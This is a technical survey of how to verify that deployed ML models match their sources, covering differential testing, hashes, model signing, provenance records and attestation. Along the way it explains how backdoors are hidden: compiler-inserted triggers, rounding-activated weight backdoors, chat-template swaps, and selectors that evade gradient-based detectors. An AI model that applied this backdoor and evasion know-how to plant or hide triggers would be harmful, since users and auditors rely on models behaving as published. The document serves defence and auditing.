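Tools that prove two graphs equivalent support only some operators and formats, so engineers usually compare a deployed model with its source by running both on the same inputs. Different outputs can reveal an added step, but ordinary software also causes differences, and a backdoor causes none until an input contains its trigger.

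### Differences without tampering

A deployed model rarely matches its source byte for byte, because export, fusion, quantisation and compilation all rewrite it. *NNSmith* (2022), which presents a tool for testing compilers, describes two stages of compilation in which the compiler converts the graph to its own internal format, then applies a series of passes that each rewrite the graph in a particular way. Comparing hashes after compilation therefore shows only that the file has changed, which is expected even without tampering.

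These rewrites should not change the model's outputs. *OODTE* (Louloudakis and Rajan, 2025) tested whether this holds for the ONNX Optimizer, the default tool for simplifying ONNX graphs. The optimizer has 47 passes, but by default it applies only those that fuse operations or eliminate unnecessary ones. Louloudakis and Rajan optimised 130 models from the official ONNX collection and ran the original and optimised versions of each on the same data, including 5,500 photographs for the image models.

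With the default passes, the optimizer crashed or produced an invalid model in 12 of the 130 cases (9.2 per cent). In 34 cases, the original and optimized models gave different outputs.

| Type of model | Tested | Output changed |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 93 | 28 |
| Object detection and segmentation | 30 | 5 |
| Text | 7 | 1 |

Most of the changes were small, and no model's highest-ranked label changed. The labels changed most in a version of ResNet-50, where the five highest-ranked labels changed for 2 per cent of images and the ten highest for 13 per cent. Some object detectors gave the same labels but placed the boxes around objects differently. For YOLOv3, the boxes from the original and optimised models overlapped by only about 85 per cent on average.

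Louloudakis and Rajan traced the changed labels to two faults. The optimizer silently upgraded older files to a newer version of the ONNX format, which altered the results of some models. The second fault was in a pass meant to merge batch normalisation, a layer that rescales values, into the layer before it. In some models, the pass wrote out the rescaling as several separate operations instead. An auditor who compared such a graph with the publisher's would find unexplained operations that no attacker had added.

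To find the faulty pass, the researchers applied each of the 47 separately and compared the results again. An examiner who finds a suspicious difference can do the same with a clean source. If one pass reproduces the difference, that pass is the likely cause. If none does, tampering becomes more plausible, but a combination of passes could also be responsible, and the study did not test combinations systematically. *DiTOX* (Louloudakis, 2026), a compiler conference paper, reports the same work with the same figures, so it is not independent confirmation.

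Converters cause similar problems. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) found that 20 real models and 320 artificially generated ones gave results that differed by more than 10⁻⁷ after conversion to ONNX. Unusual graphs seem to expose more converter faults, so an unusual model can look suspicious even if no one has tampered with it.

### Finding where two pipelines diverge

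Differential testing means giving two systems the same input and comparing the results. To trace an added step, an engineer feeds the same raw input to both pipelines and records values after preprocessing, at chosen layers, at the model's raw output and after postprocessing. The cause lies between the last point where the values match and the first point where they differ.

| First difference | An added step that could cause it |
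|---|---|
| After preprocessing | A chat template that inserts a sentence |
| At a middle layer | An operation that shifts the model's internal values towards a brand |
| At the raw output | The selector in *DeepPayload* |
| After postprocessing | Two swapped lines in a list of labels |

The input must be raw. If the engineer gives both models a photograph that one program has already resized and rescaled, the test skips preprocessing.

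A single pixel shows how clear a preprocessing difference can be. Suppose its red value is 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. One common method scales the value to between 0 and 1, subtracts a mean of 0.485 and divides by a standard deviation of 0.229:

(128/255 − 0.485) / 0.229 ≈ 0.074

Another method scales the value to between −1 and 1:

2 × 128/255 − 1 ≈ 0.004

A gap of 0.07 is far too large to be a rounding error, but the size of the gap depends on the pixel value. At 255 the two methods give about 2.249 and 1, while at 120 they give about −0.063 and −0.059. A plain grey test image could therefore almost hide the difference, so photographs with very light and very dark areas make better tests.

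A developer who chose the wrong method by mistake would produce the same numbers as an attacker who chose it on purpose. The comparison shows where the pipelines diverge, but the engineer still has to find out who made the change and why.

ML-EXray (2022) finds preprocessing errors by comparing records from a deployed model with those from a reference pipeline. FetaFix (2025) looks for faults introduced when developers convert a model from one framework to another, including errors in preprocessing and input dimensions. Louloudakis and Rajan, who helped develop FetaFix, compared it with 13 earlier tools and found that only FetaFix could locate the source of a fault. *Opdiff*, a developer's project, compares hundreds of individual PyTorch operators across inference engines but does not check preprocessing. Developers built these tools to find mistakes, and none has a published detection rate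 for deliberate tampering.

The engineer also has to decide how large a difference to ignore. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) compiled three clean image classifiers with three compilers on two types of hardware. Over 100 inputs, the largest differences between the original and compiled outputs ranged from about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², and no labels changed. In their larger tests on clean models, compilation changed at most six labels in every 10,000. One changed label among thousands is therefore weak evidence of tampering, but the same wrong label on several similar inputs is much stronger evidence.

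Quantisation causes larger differences, so the engineer should first quantise the trusted copy in the same way, as in a graph audit. Fusion can also remove some intermediate values, so the comparison has to use points that exist in both versions.

The reference model must come from the publisher. An altered ONNX file and its compiled version will produce the same outputs even when the trigger is present, because compiling the file keeps the added branch.

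### How many tests it takes to reach a trigger

A comparison covers only the inputs that someone tries. If a share p of prompts contains the trigger, the chance that n random prompts include it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, so that p = 0.0001.

| Random prompts tested | Chance of including the trigger |
|---|---|
| 500 | 4.9% |
| 5,000 | 39.3% |
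| 10,000 | 63.2% |
| 30,000 | 95.0% |

A test of 500 prompts would therefore miss the trigger about 19 times in 20. The miss rate could be even higher, because an attacker can choose a trigger that never occurs in ordinary text.

*ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to turn such tests into a statistical guarantee for compiled models. Its program runs the original and compiled models on random variations of a chosen input. It stops when it has enough evidence that the rate of disagreement is below a set limit or clearly above it, and otherwise reports that the evidence is insufficient. In 840 checks with a limit of one in 1,000, each on one input and one compiler, the program accepted 817, rejected four and reached no conclusion on 19.

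This is useful for finding accidental errors, but an accepted model could still have a trigger that occurs once in 10,000 inputs. The guarantee applies only to the inputs that the program samples, which here were slightly altered copies of a chosen example. It also assumes that the answer to one input does not depend on earlier inputs or on others in the same batch. An attacker can violate that assumption, for example by adding operations that pass data between users in a batch.

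An operator with enough computing capacity to run two copies could instead compare their outputs on real requests. This would work best against triggers that victims type on their own, such as "please answer precisely". If one request in 10,000 contained the trigger, the operator would have a 63 per cent chance of seeing a disagreement within the first 10,000 requests. If only the attacker knows the trigger, the comparison can't reveal the backdoor until the attacker sends a request containing the trigger.

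### Searching for the trigger

Neural Cleanse (2019), a widely used backdoor detector for image classifiers, searches for possible triggers. For each label, it starts with an arbitrary patch and repeatedly adjusts it so that the model assigns that label to more images. It chooses the direction of each adjustment using the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each pixel. It treats a label as suspicious if the patch needed to produce it is unusually small.

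The search works if a patch that partly resembles the trigger slightly raises the score of the attacker's label. The selector in *DeepPayload* gives no such hint, because the detector has no effect on the output until its score passes 0.5. If a better patch raises that score from 0.2 to 0.3, the selector still returns the trained network's answer. Below the threshold,

∂y/∂x = ∂b/∂x

where x is the image, y the final output and b the trained network's answer. The gradient is the same as in the clean model, so the search examines only the trained network and will probably report that it is clean. It would find the real trigger only if an adjustment happened to push the detector's score past 0.5.

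Childress and colleagues also write that this kind of search, known as trigger inversion, rarely deals with backdoors in a model's structure. Nobody seems to have published a test of Neural Cleanse on a hard switch, so the explanation is based on the calculus rather than an experiment. An examiner who can read the graph could avoid the problem by searching for an image that raises the detector's score instead of one that changes the final answer. But the examiner would first have to find the detector, and its presence is already good reason to reject the file.

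### When the compiler adds the step

An added step may also be missing from the source model. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered TVM, a popular open-source compiler, so that it added a trigger detector and a selector to every model it compiled. Inspecting the training data, weights or original graph would not reveal the backdoor, because it did not exist until compilation. An attacker could use this method by distributing compiled models, offering a compiler whose code users cannot inspect, or contributing code for a new chip to an existing compiler.

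In the text version, the trigger depends on the number of tokens between successive uses of the word "and". The researchers searched Wikipedia for their pattern and found no match. Under their assumptions, a tester who knew the type of trigger would still have 9⁷ (about 4.8 million) possible patterns to check. A determined tester could do that, but the image version has 2³⁰⁰, far too many to try. Both versions worked on every triggered input and left accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged.

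Clifford and colleagues then examined a compiled copy of BERT, a language model they used to flag harmful text. They did this with Ghidra, a program that reconstructs readable code from machine code. The backdoor left the program's top-level structure unchanged, but one function of about 12,000 lines had gained some 600 lines and called three extra functions that checked for the trigger. The names of these extra functions hinted at their purpose, but an attacker who distributes the compiled model can remove such names. Ghidra had already found 114 functions without meaningful names in the same program.

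They concluded that finding the backdoor in compiled code is generally impractical unless the examiner knows exactly what to look for. This assumes the examiner has only the altered program. An examiner who could compare it with a clean build of the same model, made with the same compiler version and settings, would spot the extra 600 lines much more easily. TVM can also keep the graph in a readable file and compile only the individual operations. The researchers avoided this mode because it makes the added branch easier to see, so cautious users have a reason to choose it.

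Other checks offer less protection. Metamorphic testing changes a model in ways that should not affect its answers, then checks that the answers stay the same. They would stay the same even with ImpNet present, because the test inputs lack the trigger. Automated code checkers look for errors such as writing outside a block of memory, and the code that inserts the backdoor contains no such error. Only a line-by-line review of the compiler would be likely to expose that code.

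A defender could run each input twice, once with a little random noise added. The noise could destroy the trigger in that copy, making the two outputs disagree. But this doubles the computation, and an attacker could design a trigger that survives the noise.

### Rebuilding from the source

Clifford and colleagues urge users of safety-critical models to reject compiled models and any compiler whose code they cannot verify. Users can instead rebuild the deployed model by obtaining the weights, architecture and preprocessing code from the original publisher, building a compiler from reviewed source code, and converting and compiling the model in-house.

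Rebuilding the deployed model from its source removes any step that a re-uploader or a compromised conversion service added, whatever its trigger, because the new build uses none of their files. The user does not need to know whether the supplied copy was malicious. Clifford and colleagues accept that stricter control of compilers may mean slower models and support for fewer chips.

But rebuilding requires a source, and many publishers of converted files do not name one. It also requires a trustworthy copy of the program that builds the compiler. In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler can insert a backdoor into the programs it compiles, including new copies of itself, even when the backdoor appears nowhere in the compiler's source code.

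### When an honest compiler activates a backdoor

A trusted toolchain does not help if the publisher is the attacker. Chen and colleagues created models that behave normally until an unmodified compiler processes them. The backdoor is in the weights, and the tiny rounding differences that compilation causes activate it, so the attack needs no added step.

Suppose the trigger makes a value early in the network equal 5.000000 in the original model and 5.000001 in the compiled one. The attacker sets a threshold between these two numbers, so that one unit is inactive before compilation and active afterwards. The attacker also trains the later layers to output a chosen label whenever that unit is active.

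The researchers tested six image classifiers with three compilers, on ordinary processors and graphics chips. Before compilation, the models gave the attacker's label for 0.6 to 10.8 per cent of triggered images, roughly what chance would produce. After compilation, they did so for 96.6 to 100 per cent. On ordinary images, the original and compiled models agreed at least 99.91 per cent of the time, compared with at least 99.94 per cent for clean models. Comparing the models only on ordinary images would therefore be very unlikely to reveal the attack.

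Neural Cleanse and three other detectors gave the uncompiled models scores similar to those of clean models. Chen and colleagues did not run the detectors after compilation. Methods that need gradients would be hard to use on compiled models, because compilers usually remove the functions that calculate gradients.

An attacker can also target one combination of compiler and hardware. In one test, the backdoor worked on 99.79 per cent of triggered images with PyTorch's compiler on a graphics chip, but only at chance level in five other combinations. Tests should therefore use the exact compiled model and the same type of hardware as the deployment. The attack depends on rounding, so an equivalence proof that treats numbers as exact would not expose it.

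Chen and colleagues also looked for similar effects in 100 of the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, with no attacker involved. For 31 of them, they constructed "natural triggers", image patterns that reliably changed the label after compilation. But they started from images adjusted to make the two highest scores almost equal, so even a tiny rounding difference could reverse their order. They also acknowledge that the patterns are relatively large. The finding is better evidence that compiled models can disagree with their sources when the top scores are nearly tied than that popular models contain a usable backdoor.

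Fine-tuning weakened the deliberate backdoor but did not fully remove it. On three of the models, it cut the attack's success rate from about 100 per cent to 24, 18 and 5 per cent, compared with 10, 10 and 1 per cent for clean models.

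## What do hashes, signatures and bills of materials prove?

A user who rebuilds a model in-house still needs to know that the downloaded weights, graph and template are the publisher's own. Hashes and signatures can confirm this, but only for the parts of the model that the hash covers.

### Weights, files or graph

A program can hash the weights alone, every file in the model's folder, or a normalised description of the graph.

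| Change to the model | Weights only | All files | Normalised graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added node | Usually missed | Caught | Caught |
| Altered chat template | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Bytes appended to the file | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Harmless format conversion | No alarm if every number stays the same | False alarm | No alarm if normalisation undoes the converter's changes |

The first column looks safer than it is, because people tend to think of the weights as the model. Fogel and colleagues write a model file as a pair, M = (θ, T), where θ is the weights and T the template. The attacker distributes M′ = (θ, T′). Suppose someone does this to the gardening assistant that mentions tulips. With short invented hashes (real ones usually have 64 characters), a comparison looks like this:

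| What the user hashes | Publisher's file | Re-uploaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Chat template | 52b0 | e94d |
| Whole file | 0af3 | b618 |

A check that stops at the first row passes the altered copy. It also passes an edited graph, and Schulz and colleagues conclude that ordinary checksums of the weights are ineffective against ShadowLogic. *DeepPayload* is a partial exception because its detector has its own weights. A program that hashed every number in the file would detect them, but one that looked up only the publisher's layers by name would not.

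Hashing all the files is the best choice for anyone who wants exactly what the publisher released. But every conversion produces a new hash, and most people run converted models.

### Hashing the graph itself

Schulz and colleagues propose three measures for this part of the problem. The first is to hash or sign the full ONNX graph definition as well as the weights, so that any change to the operators' connections or order invalidates the signature.

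To ignore harmless differences in node names and listing order, as a graph audit does, a hash can follow the connections:

h(v) = H(operator of v, settings of v, h(u₁), …, h(uₖ))

H is an ordinary hash function, v is a node, and u₁ to uₖ are the sources of its inputs. The program works from the model's inputs to its outputs, whose hashes represent the whole graph. An added selector changes the output's hash because the output now comes from an addition instead of the classifier's last layer. Schulz and colleagues don't specify a procedure like this. Fused or quantised graphs would still need the normalisation that a graph audit requires.

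A graph hash can include the values of the weights or only their shapes. If it includes only the shapes, all fine-tuned versions of a model share one hash, which is convenient, but the hash doesn't detect a changed constant.

The second proposal is a public registry of graph hashes for verified releases from companies such as Meta and Microsoft, which organisations could periodically check their own copies against. The third is for companies to automatically compare a model's graph with a stored baseline whenever they redeploy the model, and to have a person review any difference. Schulz and colleagues expect this to take little effort, since ShadowLogic adds constants and control-flow nodes that are easy to list. But if a company made its baseline from an altered download, the comparison would not reveal the alteration.

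None of the three proposals has been implemented or had its error rate measured. Schulz and colleagues told the ONNX team about ShadowLogic, but their paper doesn't mention a response or any plan by the project to adopt the measures. Their absence matters less for a file that comes straight from its publisher, because a signature over the whole ONNX file already covers the graph inside it.

### How a publisher signs a model

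The most widely supported way to sign a whole model is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that treats weights, settings and tokeniser as one unit. The publisher can sign with an ordinary key, with a company certificate, or through Sigstore, a free service that spares developers from storing a secret key for years. With Sigstore, signing goes like this:

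1. The program hashes each file and writes the paths and hashes into a list, the manifest.
2. The publisher logs in to an existing account, for example at Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and receives a short-lived token that confirms the identity.
3. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that ties this identity to a newly made key. The certificate expires after about ten minutes.
4. The program signs the manifest with the key and then discards the key.
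5. Sigstore records the event in a public log that accepts new entries but no deletions.
6. The program saves the manifest, signature, certificate and proof of the log entry in a small separate file.

Because that file is separate, signing changes nothing in the model itself.

According to the documentation for securesign's *Model Transparency*, the program first checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected identity, then hashes the model's files again and compares the results with the signed manifest. The user has to supply the expected identity and the login provider, since neither has a sensible default. People are most likely to get this step wrong, and a script that accepted any valid signature would also accept one made by an attacker.

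Google (2025), whose engineers helped to write the software, argues that the log prevents a publisher or hub from showing different users different versions of the same model without anyone noticing. Publishers who monitor the log can also find signatures in their name that they didn't make, but only after a thief has used their stolen identity.

The software-security company Chainguard reported a serious flaw in Sigstore on 22 November 2026, and the maintainers released fixes for the Go, Rust and Python versions the same day. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* explains that Sigstore's software accepted one degenerate value as a public key, and that with this key a single fixed signature passes the check for every message. Because of how Sigstore handled timestamps, someone who had stolen one login token could keep signing new files indefinitely, even though the certificate expired after ten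 minutes. The model-signing package uses Sigstore's Python version, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* notes, so anyone who verifies models should update that version.

### Which files the signature covers

By default, the signature covers every file in the model's folder except the Git-related paths listed in Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, which are the folders ".git" and ".github" and the files ".gitattributes" and ".gitignore". The signature therefore covers "tokenizer_config.json", "chat_template.jinja", label lists and any scripts in the folder. If the model is a single file, such as a GGUF file, the hash covers all of it, including the embedded template and any bytes after the last tensor.

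The signer can exclude more files from the signature. The documentation's example excludes "README.md", which is harmless. If a publisher also excluded "chat_template.jinja", anyone could rewrite the template and verification would still succeed. Sigstore tells users to apply the same settings when they sign and when they verify, but a careful user should also check that the manifest lists the template.

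The list of exclusions may grow. *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures* (Bean, 2025) proposed leaving out signature files and similar records by default, so that people could add new signed statements about a model without invalidating the original signature. In April 2026, the maintainers put the change on hold until they have a general policy on exclusions. Their caution seems right, because excluding files by name lets an intruder add unchecked content under those names. The exclusions are safe only while no program that loads the model reads those files.

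Sigstore's program hashes only files in the model's folder, so it can't detect a change to the resizing code in a phone app or to a table that a TensorFlow operation fetches from a server. It hashes whole files or, for speed, pieces of about 1 GB, without interpreting the graph. Its documentation mentions hashing individual tensors only as a possible later addition.

### Who signs models, and who checks

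NVIDIA has the most complete signing programme. Since March 2025, it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes the company as the first major hub to do so. The signed files include ONNX models, so NGC is one place where users can check a graph against a signature today.

NVIDIA signs each model just before publication, after training, optimisation and packaging. One of its examples is Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA's signature shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA published, but not whether they match what Meta released. If someone had added a branch during optimisation, the signature would cover that branch too.

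Other companies sign particular families of models. IBM signs its Granite models, though its *Signature verification* labels the feature experimental. The document gives users the command to run and the IBM identity to expect. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced signatures for all the Command models the company hosts on Hugging Face. A publisher can evidently sign models on a hub without the hub taking part.

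It is less clear whether Kaggle, Google's hub for data scientists, has adopted OMS. HiddenLayer, which helped develop the standard, lists Kaggle among the hubs "actively adopting" it. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says in one sentence that OMS is part of Kaggle but elsewhere calls the work a prototype and an experiment, which is probably more accurate. In the prototype, the hub signs each model with the uploader's identity during upload, then checks the signature and displays a "signed" label. Neither the case study nor Google's announcement mentions signatures on Google's open models.

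Most model files that people download are unsigned. Fogel and colleagues estimate that GGUF accounts for about 89.5 per cent of the quantised models on Hugging Face, and write that people redistribute these files without signatures or any record of who has handled them. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that many repositories offer limited cryptographic assurance of where a model came from.

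When a model is signed, the operator usually has to check the signature by hand. NIM, NVIDIA's packaged software for running models, automatically compares the checksums of the files it downloads, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate procedure. The operator looks up a 64-character profile code, uses it to find the model version, downloads the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and runs the verification command. The certificate is downloaded from NVIDIA's own server at the time of the check, so using a copy saved earlier would give better protection against an intruder who controlled that server.

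Google announced in April 2025 that it planned to build signing into hubs and machine-learning frameworks so that developers would not have to change their code. NVIDIA's and IBM's instructions don't yet rely on any such automatic check. One exception is an add-on for Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many servers. According to Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes*, the add-on is meant to establish that a model running there is the one it is supposed to be.

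### Valid signatures on malicious files

A signature identifies who signed a file, but the signer can be malicious. Under Kaggle's design, the account Mir2k could have uploaded its two models containing trojans and received a "signed" label for both. The label would have been correct, because the files did come from Mir2k and nobody had changed them since.

If a company signs a model during training, everyone verifies it before each use, and the training infrastructure is not compromised, signing guarantees that the model hasn't changed since it was signed. Users still have to trust the company, its staff and its export tools. Google therefore overstates the benefit when it writes that, under these conditions, the approach "guarantees that each model user can trust the model".

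Hashes have a similar limit. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, points out that a recorded hash can show whether the bytes have changed since someone recorded it, but not whether they were ever the right bytes. A user who recorded the hash of one of Mir2k's files on 25 November 2026 would have noticed the new template the next day, because the hash no longer matched. But the file already had the Windows program at its end when the hash was recorded, so the hash would not have revealed it.

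Signing mainly protects against impersonation and against changes made to a model on its way to the user. The account behind the fake OpenAI repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter" could not have produced a signature in OpenAI's name without stealing an identity or a key. But signing protects users only if the real publisher signs its models and users know that it does. As long as unsigned models are normal, users have no reason to hesitate when a signature is missing. The value of each signature therefore depends partly on how many other publishers sign, and few do at present.

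Signatures also help after an attack. An investigator can see which identity signed a bad file, search the public log for other files from the same signer, and warn the people who use those files.

### Recording how someone made the file

Quantisation is the most common reason a publisher's signature no longer applies to a model file. When a volunteer quantises a model, the hash changes, so the publisher's signature on the original hash can't verify the new file, even if the volunteer converted the model honestly. The volunteer can sign the new hash, but then the user has to trust the volunteer.

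Build provenance can reconnect the two. It is a signed statement of how someone produced a file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), the leading standard for ordinary software, has a form of provenance that names the source repository, the exact version of the source and the automated process that built the file. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, distinguishes this from a plain signature, which only binds the bytes to a key. For a quantised model, the statement would amount to:

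builder B ran converter C with settings s on h₀ and produced h₁

A user could then check that the publisher signed h₀, that B signed the statement, and that the downloaded file has the hash h₁. If the converter produces the same bytes every time, anyone can repeat the conversion and check whether the output has the hash h₁. Otherwise, the user has to trust B's statement.

Who B is therefore matters a great deal. A volunteer who quantises a model on a laptop can swap the template and leave the swap out of the statement. An independent service that runs the conversion and signs the record would make this much harder. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, has worked in a similar way for decades. According to Nesbitt, it builds its packages on its own machines from source code that a vetted group uploads, whereas programming language registries accept files that people have built anywhere.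 Model hubs currently resemble those registries. If a hub quantised models itself, it could offer users the small file with a record that didn't come from a re-uploader.

Even an accurate record can describe a malicious build. In December 2024, intruders compromised Ultralytics, the company behind several popular YOLO models. The first malicious releases came from the company's real release process and carried valid attestations, which are signed records that the process produces automatically. The intruders uploaded a later batch with a stolen access token, and those releases had no attestations. Nesbitt reports that investigators used this difference to tell the two batches apart. Requiring a valid attestation would have protected users from only the later batch.

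Provenance for models is still at an early stage. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), presents signing as the foundation for more detailed records. It describes signed provenance as a goal for future releases of the OMS library. Experience with ordinary software suggests that progress could be slow. Nesbitt cites a study of 1,523 SLSA-related GitHub issues, which found that the main obstacles were complicated implementation and unclear communication.

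If someone re-uploads a model's files unchanged but leaves out the separate signature file, the hashes still match, but users have no signature to verify. In ralphbean's issue *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, OMS developers were still discussing how such files should accompany a model from its trainer to a hub and then to a company's own storage.

For files with no record, Cisco released a tool in April 2026 that estimates whether two language models share an origin. It first compares their architectures. If that is inconclusive, it compares features of the weights that tend to survive fine-tuning, such as the distances between the numerical representations of different words. According to Help Net Security, the tool is meant for checking claims about a model's origin, for example when someone presents a modified copy as a model trained from scratch.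 A match is not evidence that the copy is clean, because the models would still match if a re-uploader had edited only the template and left the weights unchanged.

### What a bill of materials adds

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what a product contains. For software, it usually gives each component's name, version and supplier, often with a licence and a hash. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and both can also describe models and datasets. According to ralphbean's *OMS model signature and other attestations*, an OMS signature helps verify that a model is authentic and unchanged, SLSA provenance describes how it was built, and a bill of materials lists its components, training data and parent models. All three can use the same format for signed statements.

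On its own, a bill of materials is only a claim by the person who wrote it. A signature shows who made the claim and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the list is complete. An attacker who adds a condition to a template has no reason to list it.

A bill of materials is more useful when a program acts on it. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) tested a group of servers that read a model's CycloneDX bill of materials before deployment. The servers refused a model because of its licence, even though its signature was valid. An operator could write a similar rule to refuse any model whose template hash is not on an approved list. The published result concerns only licences, so it shows that servers can enforce such rules but not that they catch tampering.

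A rule of that kind needs a list that includes the template. Many lists cover only software. For example, NVIDIA supplies one with each NIM package and describes it as a list of the libraries inside, which customers can check for vulnerable versions. An edited chat template would not appear in that list.

Fogel and Hofman have proposed a change to CycloneDX that would make the chat template a separate component that publishers could sign on its own. The summary that OWASP published of their November 2026 talk calls provenance for the template "the missing control" and describes it as a signature and hash that accompany the template. It doesn't report that CycloneDX has accepted the proposal.

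The change would help users of quantised copies, since an OMS signature already covers the template in the publisher's own files. Quantisation changes the weights and the hash of the whole file, but it need not change the template at all. If the publisher signed H(T), a user could extract the template from any volunteer's GGUF file, hash it and compare the result with the signed value, without trusting the volunteer or needing a record of the conversion. This check would have exposed the altered templates in both November campaigns if the publishers of the original models had signed theirs.

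It would also reject volunteers' repairs to faulty templates. Anyone who repaired a template would have to sign the new version, and each user would have to decide whether to accept that signature in place of the publisher's.

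## How can a user check that the approved pipeline is the one that runs?

A valid hash or signature protects a user only if the program loads the same bytes that the user checked. Until spring 2026, Hugging Face's Diffusers library, which runs image, video and audio models, could check one version of a repository and load another. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) gave the details in July, when the library had about 7 million downloads a month.

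### The gap between the check and the load

Some repositories contain their own Python code for running the model. The Diffusers setting "trust_remote_code" should block that code unless the user allows it. Before version 0.38.0, loading a model from the hub took four steps:

1. The library requested the repository's configuration file.
2. It stopped with an error if that file called for custom code that the user had not allowed.
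3. It requested the rest of the repository, including a second copy of the configuration file.
4. It read the second copy and ran any custom code named there.

By default, both requests fetched the newest version. If an attacker changed the repository between them, the library checked a harmless configuration and then used a malicious one. Zaban and Shani measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026), the advisory for this flaw, gives about 0.5 seconds.

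An attacker could not reliably time a switch to catch one chosen victim in such a short gap, but the owner of a popular repository could switch to the hostile version and back many times and catch whoever happened to be between the two requests. If r people per second start a first download and the gap lasts w seconds, the attacker catches an average of r × w people per switch. With 10,000 first downloads a day and a gap of 0.3 seconds, that is about 0.035 people per switch, or one victim for every 29 switches. Anyone who started a download while the hostile version was in place would see the safeguard's error message, so the attacker would need to switch back quickly.

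Other flaws did not depend on timing. If the user named no custom pipeline, the loader turned the missing name into the word "None" and ran a file called "None.py" if the repository had one. The safeguard did not check for that file. GCVE's *GHSA-98H9-4798-4Q5V* (2026) explains that loading a model from a local folder skipped the safeguard because the check was part of the download function. Version 0.38.0, released around 1 May 2026, moved the check to the point where the library loads custom code.

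Zaban and Shani found a similar gap in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models. After a user has reviewed and allowed a repository's code, some loading methods fetch a newer version of it. The library prints a warning but still runs the new version.

These flaws suggest a three-part rule. First, the user requests one exact commit instead of the newest version. According to OSV, this closes the gap between the two requests, because both then return the same content. In Transformers, the custom code has its own revision setting, which also needs a fixed value. Second, the user hashes the downloaded files and compares the hashes with the approved values. Third, the user loads those same files from a folder that nobody else can write to, with further downloads turned off. The gap reopens if the program fetches or reopens a file that someone could have replaced since the check.

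Following the rule would not have stopped "None.py", because an older version of Diffusers would have run that file from a fixed revision every time. According to The Hacker News, the library's maintainers suggested that people who could not update search the local copy for unexpected Python files before loading it.

### What has to match besides the model file

Even a user who loads exactly the approved model file can get different results, because other parts of the pipeline are stored elsewhere.

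| Part | What could differ while the model file stays the same |
|---|---|
| Tokeniser | Vocabulary entries and normalisation rules |
| Chat template and any override | A start-up option can replace the template in the model file |
| Preprocessing code | Image size, colour scaling, cleaning of text |
| Request handler | Server code can add text to a prompt or send some requests to another model |
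| Runtime and its version | Compiler, optimisation passes and default settings |
| Generation settings | Randomness, forbidden words and stopping rules |
| Output filters | Code can rewrite or block a reply after the model finishes |

An operator can combine the approved parts into one value:

m = H(H(c₁), H(c₂), …, H(cₖ))

Here H is a hash function and c₁ to cₖ are the files and settings in a fixed order. The server can recompute m when it starts and exit if the result differs from the recorded value. Operators can easily forget that a separate template overrides the one in the GGUF file. If they hash the GGUF file and then start the server with a separate template, they have recorded a template that the server doesn't use. The calculation also covers only what is on disk, so it would miss a wrapper that loading code installs in memory.

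This works for people who control the machine. Someone who rents a model over the internet sees only a prompt and a reply. The provider could report any value of m, so the renter needs evidence that the provider can't make up.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation gets that evidence from hardware. Some processors can run a program in a protected environment that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. When the environment starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads, called the measurement. To check the measurement, the user sends a fresh random number. The hardware returns the measurement, the random number and a public key, all signed with a key that the user can trace to the manufacturer.

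The user verifies the signature, checks that the random number is the one just sent, which rules out a replayed old reply, and compares the measurement with the expected value. If all three checks pass, the user encrypts requests with the public key so that only the measured environment can read them. The expected value has to come from someone who has reviewed the software and built it from source. If it comes from the provider alone, it may be the measurement of an altered pipeline.

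*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) gives timings for a system that attests a gateway, a program that passes users' requests to a model provider. The system is built on Nitro, Amazon's technology for protected environments. In 95 per cent of cases, checking the attestation took at most 4.8 milliseconds and setting up the encrypted session took at most 4.0. Both steps happen once per session. The researchers also sent 30 live requests through the gateway to a model listed as gpt-5.5, and all 30 completed.

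The measurement covers the gateway's own code, so it would reveal whether someone had rebuilt the gateway to insert text into prompts or edit replies. It doesn't cover the provider's template, model or output filters, which run on other machines. The 9 milliseconds are therefore the overhead of attesting a relay, and attesting a whole inference server could add much more time or only a little more.

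*AttestLLM* (2025) describes attestation for models that run on a user's device. Each time the model has generated a set number of tokens, a protected environment checks a few randomly chosen layers and resets the device if the check fails. Suppose an attacker has altered one of 32 layers, each round checks four, and the check always recognises an altered layer. One round would miss the change 87.5 per cent of the time (28/32), but 20 rounds would all miss it only about 7 per cent of the time. Checking more layers would not help detect an edited chat template, because the edit does not alter any layer.

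The gap between checking and loading can reappear here, because the measurement describes only the software that the hardware loaded at the start. If that software later reads a template from a disk outside the protected environment, the measurement does not cover the template. To close the gap, the measured software has to contain the approved hashes and check each file against them as it reads it.

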